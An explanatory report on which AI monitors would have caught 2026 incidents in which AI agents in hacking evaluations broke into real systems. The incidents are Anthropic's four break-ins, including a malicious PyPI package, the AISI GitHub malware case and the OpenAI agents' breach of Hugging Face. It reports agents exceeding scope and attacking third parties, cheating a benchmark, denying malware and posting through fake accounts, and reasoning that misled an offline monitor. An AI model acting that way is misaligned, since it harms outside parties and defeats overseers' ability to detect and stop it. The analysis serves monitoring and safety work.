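# Which monitoring techniques would have caught past AI misuse and deployment failures

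## Kinds of monitoring and how they are tested on past cases

AI monitoring means examining how people use an AI system, and what the system does, for signs of harm. Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training doesn't always work, because users find wordings that get around it. A model that works for hours on its own can also do damage nobody asked for. So the companies also use software and staff to check what users ask and what the models do. A monitor is any process that does this checking, whether a program or a person carries it out.

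Many AI failures became public in 2025 and 2026. AI agents broke into real companies' systems, coding tools deleted data, chatbots reinforced users' delusions, and hackers ran whole campaigns with AI help. Some of these failures got past monitors, and others happened where testers had deliberately switched the monitors off. Judging whether a different monitor would have caught them, and how early, requires knowing what data each kind of monitor uses, what it can stop, and how it can be tested on past events.

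### What the monitors read

Monitors also differ in when they run. A blocking monitor runs during use and can stop a reply or an action before it takes effect, while an offline monitor reads stored logs afterward and can only report what it finds. Providers commonly use both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more expensive classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and offline monitors periodically review the accumulated logs.

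The narrowest monitors check one message at a time. Most are classifiers, models that score a text for one kind of harm and flag it when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent users. OpenAI checks prompts, replies and uploaded files in ChatGPT this way. A flag typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and only in very limited cases to a ban.

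The obstacle to screening one model with another is the computing cost. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that screening one of Anthropic's larger models with a smaller one raised this cost by about a quarter. The team cut the cost of their strongest classifier more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy, by first using one that costs very little to run to filter out obviously safe inputs. Newer designs can work without a second model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to score every token (a word or piece of a word). With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language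 model reading the text. Because the score updates with every token, this type of monitor can interrupt a reply partway through.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a message that seems harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Attackers create such patterns on purpose in decomposition attacks, where they split a harmful job into requests that look innocent. A monitor that reads the whole conversation may catch this, and if it runs live it can hold back the next reply. Much conversation review happens on logs, though, and is limited by reviewers' time. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for this job that gives a continuous score, so a team can set the threshold by how many false alarms it can handle.

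A monitor can check an agent's actions as well as its text. An agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step it reads what has happened so far and either writes text or issues a tool call, such as a command to run code or send an email. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of break-ins by its own models describes the "auto mode" of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this mode, a classifier checks each proposed tool call before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows it. If the classifier denies a call, the agent receives the reason and continues, but after three denials in a row the user has to decide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter version for the company's test environments. That classifier blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a human when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

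Prompt injection attacks are a good reason to monitor an agent's actions in particular. In these attacks, the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email, while the user's own words are innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scored monitors on such attacks using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Monitors that judged the agent's action scored 0.99, compared with 0.52 for those that judged the content of the conversation.

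Agent monitors can also work offline. OpenAI uses one to review its own staff's coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that in five months the system covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate internal testing. The system might eventually check actions before they happen, if OpenAI can make it fast enough.

Besides text, a monitor that follows an account over weeks can use account signals: payment details, network address, volume, timing and links to other accounts. The usual remedy at the account level is a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures don't show what share of bans were mistaken, because many wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

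Monitoring by account works less well when a business stands between the provider and the public, because one account may have thousands of people behind it. Anthropic can pinpoint a violation more precisely if the business passes along scrambled user IDs, but not every business does. Some customers also have zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs, so an offline monitor has no logs to check.

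Attackers can spread their work over many accounts so that each transcript (the stored record of a session) looks harmless. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack and found that a standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. Their own monitor groups similar sessions from different users as they arrive, and sends a group to a language model for review once enough weak signs of misuse have accumulated. It can refuse a request immediately. It added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic and caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors, although this advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

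Account signals help here too. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) quotes a provider that noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts that were copying its model. The provider says it often bans such accounts within two hours, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Content alone is less effective for finding the whole network. One test based on what the accounts asked flagged only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign, though at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign.

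Finally, a monitor can watch the data leaving a computer system rather than the AI itself. Ordinary security tools do this, and they can block traffic as well as report it. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, an alarm went off on 28 July 2026 when data began leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' misconduct began on 25 July, and the institute concedes that monitoring designed to watch the test in real time could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

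Human review usually starts with an automated flag. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says that experts review a case only when a classifier flags potential abuse. A case that no classifier flags may therefore never reach a human reviewer unless a lead comes from outside the company.

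Outside leads are fairly common. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports alongside automated detection, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among the sources of its investigations. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. The study covered production incidents in general, so the share for misuse could be quite different.

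### Running a monitor on an old case

A retrospective test runs a monitor on the records of a known failure to see whether, and when, the monitor would have flagged the failure. Getting those records is harder than it sounds. When Anthropic first searched for security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, it went through roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

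Next, the tester must choose the monitor's version, inputs (for example, whether it reads the model's written reasoning) and threshold before looking at any results, because anyone can catch a known attack by lowering the threshold far enough. The monitor then processes the record in chronological order, without access to later events, and the tester compares the time of the first flag with the time of the harm.

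The comparison takes some care. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. If σₜ is the monitor's suspicion score at message t, and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

t* = min { t : σₜ ≥ θ }

and the monitor earns credit only if t* falls inside the window. In their worked example an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 25 counts. One at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 is premature because nothing has gone wrong yet. All the monitors they tested timed decomposition attacks poorly, including some that looked very good on measures that give credit for a flag anywhere.

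Tests on real cases also produce premature flags. Anthropic ran its hacking classifiers over the transcripts of three break-ins, and they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the instructions had ended, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Blocking the models at that point would have prevented the break-ins. But such early flags are poor evidence that the classifiers can tell a break-in from an exercise. Anthropic also scored the models' actions separately from the instructions.

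These tests all replay a fixed transcript, so they can't show how the agent would have responded to the monitor. Anthropic's replay showed that auto mode would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in one incident. But after the first denial, the model would have received a different message and might have acted differently, so the rest of the transcript might never have happened.

Resampling deals with this at least partly. The tester cuts the transcript at a chosen point, inserts the block, and runs the model again from there. Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block with similar actions and was blocked again. Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these trials. It warns that the simulated responses of the outside world are never quite right, and that the misbehaviour already in the transcript may push the model to continue.

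The result of a replay also depends on what the tester counts as a block. Alfano and colleagues estimate that their monitor cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. They count every attack flagged by the end of the response as stopped, which is accurate only if the service withholds the response, and any action in it, until the check is complete.

### Measuring how well a monitor did

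Suppose a provider has 1,000 conversations and knows that 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 8 of the harmful ones and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 8 out of 28, or about 29%. So although the monitor flags only about 2% of harmless conversations, most of what it sends to reviewers is harmless. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as harmful conversations become rarer.

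Time to detection is the delay between the start of the harmful activity and the first flag. If a break-in begins at 10:00, the stolen files leave at 10:30 and the flag comes at 10:40, detection took 40 minutes and came ten minutes too late to stop the theft. Brown and colleagues measure the delay in the attacker's turns instead of minutes, and score a missed attack at its full length so that a monitor can't look fast by catching only the easy cases.

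Published figures are hard to compare because they use different units. Alfano and colleagues count harmful passages, while Brown and colleagues count a whole campaign as caught if the monitor denies at least one harmful request in it. All of these measures except the time of a flag also need ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of which cases were harmful. Researchers who build a benchmark can supply it, but in a live service, recall on known failures leaves out those nobody discovered.

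### Four questions and three grades of evidence

Another monitor would have helped in a particular case only if it could have seen the activity and flagged it, someone would have acted in time, and that action would have prevented the harm. Each of these failures needs a different fix. For example, a better classifier doesn't help if the session was never logged or if flags wait in a queue over the weekend. Prevention is the hardest condition to judge because it concerns something that did not happen. A banned user might have opened a new account or gone to another company's model.

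The evidence for these answers also varies widely in strength. The strongest is a published quantitative test that describes what the monitor was, what it read and how much it flagged. Anthropic's auto-mode replay is one example, although the company was evaluating its own work.

A company's statement is weaker evidence when it comes without data, and one document can contain claims with and without it. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for escape attempts "reliably catch these behaviors", but it gives no figures, and it built those monitors after the incidents. OpenAI similarly says, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that its internal coding monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported. That is encouraging, but outsiders cannot check it, and the cases employees noticed may have been the easy ones to detect.

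The weakest grade of evidence is an outsider's inference from court papers, press reports or a company's own account that a certain monitor should have worked. Such an inference can be sensible, and is sometimes the best evidence available, but the person making it has usually lacked both the transcript and the monitor needed to test it.

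## Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests

The most detailed published replay of a real failure through monitors covers four break-ins by Anthropic's own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed the fourth on 9 September and contains the replay.

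All four incidents happened while Anthropic was testing how well its models can hack, using capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed left the machines online. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models ran without the classifiers that accompany Anthropic's released models, which is normal when a developer measures what a model can do.

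Anthropic is most concerned about the case of Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned that a user at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, but it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to access the vendor's live database.

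In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it took about 1,800 actions against the fictional target without finding the flag, then downloaded the real company's user records and deleted an account.

The third case involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it on the open internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's systems, and stopped when it identified the company as real.

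The fourth break-in was the earliest, in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts also failed. It then got into a stranger's machine, found a password there, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information.

### Who noticed at the time

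When Anthropic contacted the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, it initially reached two, and neither had detected anything. At least one of the three could have, because inside the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, the model came across users such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

PyPI did quarantine the package within 18 minutes of its publication on 18 July, according to Hakan (2026), who checked the registry's public log for *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter. The package's entry in OSV's public database of malicious software, *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), is dated 11:43 UTC the same day. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering the malware and warning others.

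People and software caught the AI's package within minutes, with no information about the AI and no way to trace the package to its source. By then, the scanner had already leaked its credentials. An outsider later matched the package to one of Anthropic's incidents, but only after Anthropic had described the incident publicly.

Anthropic was monitoring some of its high-risk tests, a few of them live. For most tests, it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to look more closely. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified the first three incidents by 24 July.

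The delays before discovery therefore varied widely. Anthropic found the Mythos 5 break-in six days after the package was uploaded. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, about three months before the review, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. The search took about a day, so nearly all of the delay occurred because nobody was searching.

### What the searches covered

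The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The agent found three incidents involving six runs, or about one harmful run in every 23,500.

It also missed a separate batch of transcripts that included the January break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

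It would be easy to blame this miss on a poor detector. But a detector can't flag a transcript it never reads. If c is the share of harmful runs that lie within the searched transcripts, and r is the detector's recall on the transcripts it does read, then the search as a whole finds

c × r

of the harmful runs. Seven harmful runs are known. Six were among the searched transcripts and the search found all six, so c is 6/7, r is 1, and the search found 86% of the total. A better classifier would have changed nothing here, since r was already perfect as far as anyone knows. Anthropic needed a more complete list of the places where a model might have been online.

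Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the first. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments and subagent logs. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

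This is good evidence that the first search hadn't missed another large batch of break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that the detector was good, because Anthropic already knew about the four cases and what they looked like, so the detector could be expected to find them again. The first stage would also have discarded any harmful run whose transcript contained no public address, such as one in which an agent damaged the company's internal systems.

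In August, Anthropic ran monitors over its recent internal tests and found milder cases. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### What the replay found

Anthropic then replayed the first three incidents to see which of its existing monitors would have caught them. The replay didn't cover the January case or a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in that incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

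| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading from the start | First flag within 7,000 tokens | First flag within 7,000 tokens | First flag within 7,000 tokens |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
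| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged because the model described the harm |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure published | Actions and results not flagged |

The cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop customers from using Claude to hack, look best by a wide margin. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Anthropic tested the versions from Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and each flagged all three transcripts almost immediately. Anthropic concludes that this kind of attack would be very difficult to carry out through those models, which seems right on this evidence.

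The classifiers would probably have been of little use in the tests, where the break-ins happened, because they also flagged legitimate work. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was doing what the exercise asked for. If a classifier flagged 40% of the turns in a legitimate exercise, and each turn were independent of the others, the chance of getting through 20 turns without a flag would be 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If a flag ended the run, almost every exercise would end early. Under these assumptions, the classifiers would have stopped nearly all of the 141,006 runs in the first search, including the six harmful ones, for a precision of roughly 0.004%.

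The real figure may be different, because Anthropic hasn't published how often the classifiers flag ordinary exercises. It does say that it leaves them off in these tests because they flag so much. The main problem is that the classifiers detect hacking, which the models had been assigned to do, while the failure was that the models hacked the wrong targets.

Auto mode is more relevant to these incidents because it checks whether an agent's actions are dangerous and go beyond what the user wanted. It would have denied most of what Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did, and Anthropic counts both cases as ones it would have caught. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions. Anthropic suggests this is because the run looked unusually like a regular exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. That exception is sensible because auto mode would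 otherwise interfere with legitimate security work, but it also makes auto mode less likely to block a model that attacks a stranger while acting as if the exercise were still under way.

Anthropic offers some further reassurance. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, so the company thinks it unlikely that a model could get through a whole series of actions like these without the user knowing. How convincing this is depends heavily on the denial rate. If every action had the same independent chance p of being denied, the average number of actions before the first run of three denials would be

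(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

For Mythos 5, with p at 66%, the formula gives about 7 actions before the user is asked. It gives about 11 for Opus 4.7 and about 3,100 for the research model, whose entire run lasted only 1,329 actions. In practice the question would probably come sooner, because a model that retries a blocked action often gets blocked again, so denials tend to cluster. Even so, the result is strongly reassuring for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but only weakly reassuring for the research model.

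When Anthropic resampled the research model from the point where an action was blocked, the model rarely tried to continue the attack, so one well-placed denial by auto mode might have been enough to stop it. The published figures give the share of actions denied but not which ones, so it's unclear whether that denial would have come before the break-in.

### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

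Anthropic says the offline monitor would likely have missed the incident. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor consists of Claude Opus 4.8, which reads transcripts with a prompt describing what to look for, and a second filter. Its main purpose is to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless behaviour, which fairly describes what Mythos 5 did.

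Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. The monitor read this reasoning along with the model's actions and treated the activity as permitted, since uploading malware to a simulated registry would hurt nobody. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

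The model's reasoning also wasn't a fair summary of the evidence. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of them that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the rest.

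So the transcript the monitor read contained plenty of good evidence, but also a long commentary that explained the evidence away. A human reviewer reading it could easily have made the same mistake.

Opus 4.7's reasoning did not mislead the monitor in this way. The model wrote openly that it had found a real website with real users. It wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack the site because it could reach it from the exercise network and the name matched. The monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack.

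The monitor flagged the research model because of its written reasoning. Near the end of the run, at action 1,238, that reasoning identified a real company and described it as out of scope. Anthropic says the monitor would likely have missed the incident if the model hadn't identified the harm in its written reasoning. The tool calls and their results did not trigger the monitor, possibly because it is hard to tell from a transcript alone that anyone has been harmed, since a real server can look much like a practice one.

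The catch came more than 450 actions after the model had started breaking into its neighbours' systems, and it may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If the original run had gone like most of the reruns, there might have been no frank statement for the monitor to find.

If the reasoning were hidden, the monitor would therefore catch the Mythos 5 case but miss the research model's. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and reviewing anything that either version flags, should have caught everything in these three transcripts. But it would take a lot of review time if the version without reasoning also flagged half of the actions in ordinary exercises, and no published figure rules that out.

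Anthropic has said it will make the monitor more robust to biased reasoning. Meanwhile, it is running an extra classifier over its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

The same weakness could in principle have affected the search of 481 million transcripts, because its second stage also used a Claude model to read what other Claude models had done. The search did find the Mythos 5 run again, which is somewhat encouraging.

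Interrupting the model to question it, a method Anthropic used in its research, might also have worked as a monitor. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. At around action 70, shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went up, at around action 1,400, so a monitor of this kind would have had to question the model early. The wording of the question also matters. The model acknowledged harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read.

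The other method is to examine the model's internal activity, which Anthropic did with a tool that translates it into sentences. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with an internal signal that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces fabricated statements, and Anthropic regards the result as only weakly suggestive. Nobody has shown how often the tool would produce the same signal when the environment was simulated.

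### Simpler alarms

Some useful warning signs didn't require judgment about what was real. The models were supposed to be offline, so any outside connection was a fault. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 and published its package about 1,365 actions later, in a run that lasted at least ten hours. Even a fairly slow human response to a network alert would probably have come in time to prevent the publication.

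Opus 4.7 left much less time to intervene. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading email addresses at action 1,841. An alert to a human might well have come too late. The only reliable safeguards were a monitor that could block actions or a check of the connection before the test began. Anthropic listed checks of all internet access paths and real-time log monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

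Anthropic's newer blocking monitors check for unexpected internet access, but their reported success on the incidents that prompted them is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

Broken exercises were another warning sign. The research model's target went down at action 486, and the model didn't start breaking into other machines until action 772. In the January case, the model had made its target unreachable and had tried to quit before it turned to a stranger's system. A rule that paused a run whenever the target stopped responding or the model tried to give up should have stopped both. This is an inference, as Anthropic hasn't tested such a rule, but one of its experiments supports it. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target in every rerun.

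Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved before they run it, and to state in the prompt what is in and out of scope. Stating the scope should help monitors as well as models, since a monitor can hardly flag a breach of limits that were never set.

It is hard to say how the tested monitors would have handled the January incident. The cyber classifiers would presumably have flagged it, as they generally do with offensive exercises. Auto mode might have had trouble catching it, because auto mode makes allowances for exercises. The model never called its surroundings simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. Only 1% of the passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated third party. Those few might have been enough for the offline monitor to flag the incident,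 or it might have missed them among the rest.

### A revised explanation and an unfinished investigation

Anthropic's investigators had at first made much the same mistake as the offline monitor. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. Its evidence that they believed this was largely what the models had written.

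In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, conceding that the models' own statements were not enough evidence for confident claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to their recklessness in pursuing the task.

The change rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before, which a false belief that the systems weren't real can't explain very well. The model did abandon its original route to the upload when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

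The July post also presented it as somewhat encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. The 5.5% figure from the later reruns makes that look more like luck than progress, although two models Anthropic tested afterwards, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, generally behaved better than Mythos 5.

All of these results come from Anthropic, whose own models and monitors are in question, and it relied heavily on language models to grade the outputs. It has therefore commissioned METR to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

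*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that employees have. A few days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), whose reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's August risk report, without that level of access. By early December 2026, METR had not published its findings on the four break-ins, about a month after the initial eight weeks would have ended if they began with the September announcement.

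## Intrusions involving the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face

Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching transcripts. In two other cases from July 2026, at AISI and the AI company Hugging Face, security software monitoring computers and networks raised the first alarm.

### The Tor alert at AISI

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It tested seven models over 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and invented people to vouch for it.

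Detection took about three days, from 25 July to the morning of 28 July, and shutdown took at most another hour. The team running the test started reading the agent's transcript within minutes of the alert and quickly found the malicious proposal.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. An outside connection was therefore not suspicious in itself. Using Tor was suspicious, but the agent did so only to get around network restrictions on GitHub. If GitHub had let the agent connect normally, the attack would have looked much like ordinary browsing, and AISI's general security monitoring might well have missed it.

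The alert also led staff to only one run. To find the rest, AISI combined an automated scan of the transcripts with expert reading. The Record reports that the material totaled more than 212,000 messages.

AISI's technical report explains that live monitoring of such tests is difficult because permitted and forbidden behaviour can both consist of running an attack. The same problem made Anthropic's cyber classifiers impractical. The volume of messages adds to the difficulty, since a monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of them would have given staff about 2,100 false alarms to check.

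But a live monitor could have looked more narrowly for new accounts and messages to outsiders. Much of the worst behaviour was directed at people. The agent opened GitHub accounts, emailed the project's maintainers and posted as an independent reviewer. Breaking into a simulated network shouldn't require any of that, so such a monitor would probably have raised few false alarms, although this is only an inference from AISI's description.

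There was also time to act, as the timeline of the most serious run in Willison (2026), a weblog post on the technical report, covers 34.5 hours. During that run, someone on GitHub warned publicly that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to support the denial. As with Mythos 5's package on PyPI, an outsider who saw only the code recognised it as malicious, but presumably did not know whose agent had written it.

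In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack, not whether a monitor would have flagged it. Anthropic did not include this incident when it replayed its own monitors. AISI's view that purpose-built monitoring could have caught the agent sooner is sensible, but it is not based on a test.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI

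Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running OpenAI models broke into its production systems. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on it. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. They exploited flaws in that server to get online.

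Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, so Hugging Face took about two to five days to notice.

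The weekend may account for part of that delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal in this case had to wait. Fortune (2026) reported that the intruder took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Failed attempts give a security monitor extra chances to detect an intrusion.

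Hugging Face recognised that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model was behind it. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines.

OpenAI took longer to learn of its role, doing so about nine days after the first data left Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual identity and access requests on its research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted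 Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion.

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without it, OpenAI might have remained unaware of the intrusion until Hugging Face traced the intruder. Hugging Face had a lead, because its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

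### Two alerts before the attack

OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm twice before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 27 June the security software flagged a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for services it can connect to. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

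The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

The earliest of these alerts came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders investigated it and understood roughly what was going on, so a better detector would have added little. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. A port sweep is also easy to excuse in a hacking test, the difficulty AISI describes. A rule that paused any test in which isolated agents started communicating with each other would have been more useful.

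OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI also says that monitors it wasn't running would have caught the agents. Its production classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is weak evidence because these classifiers, like Anthropic's cyber classifiers, also flag the hacking that the exercise called for. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an auto-review mode in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. This is stronger evidence, although OpenAI gives no exact rate and doesn't say how often auto-review would flag legitimate work in the same test.

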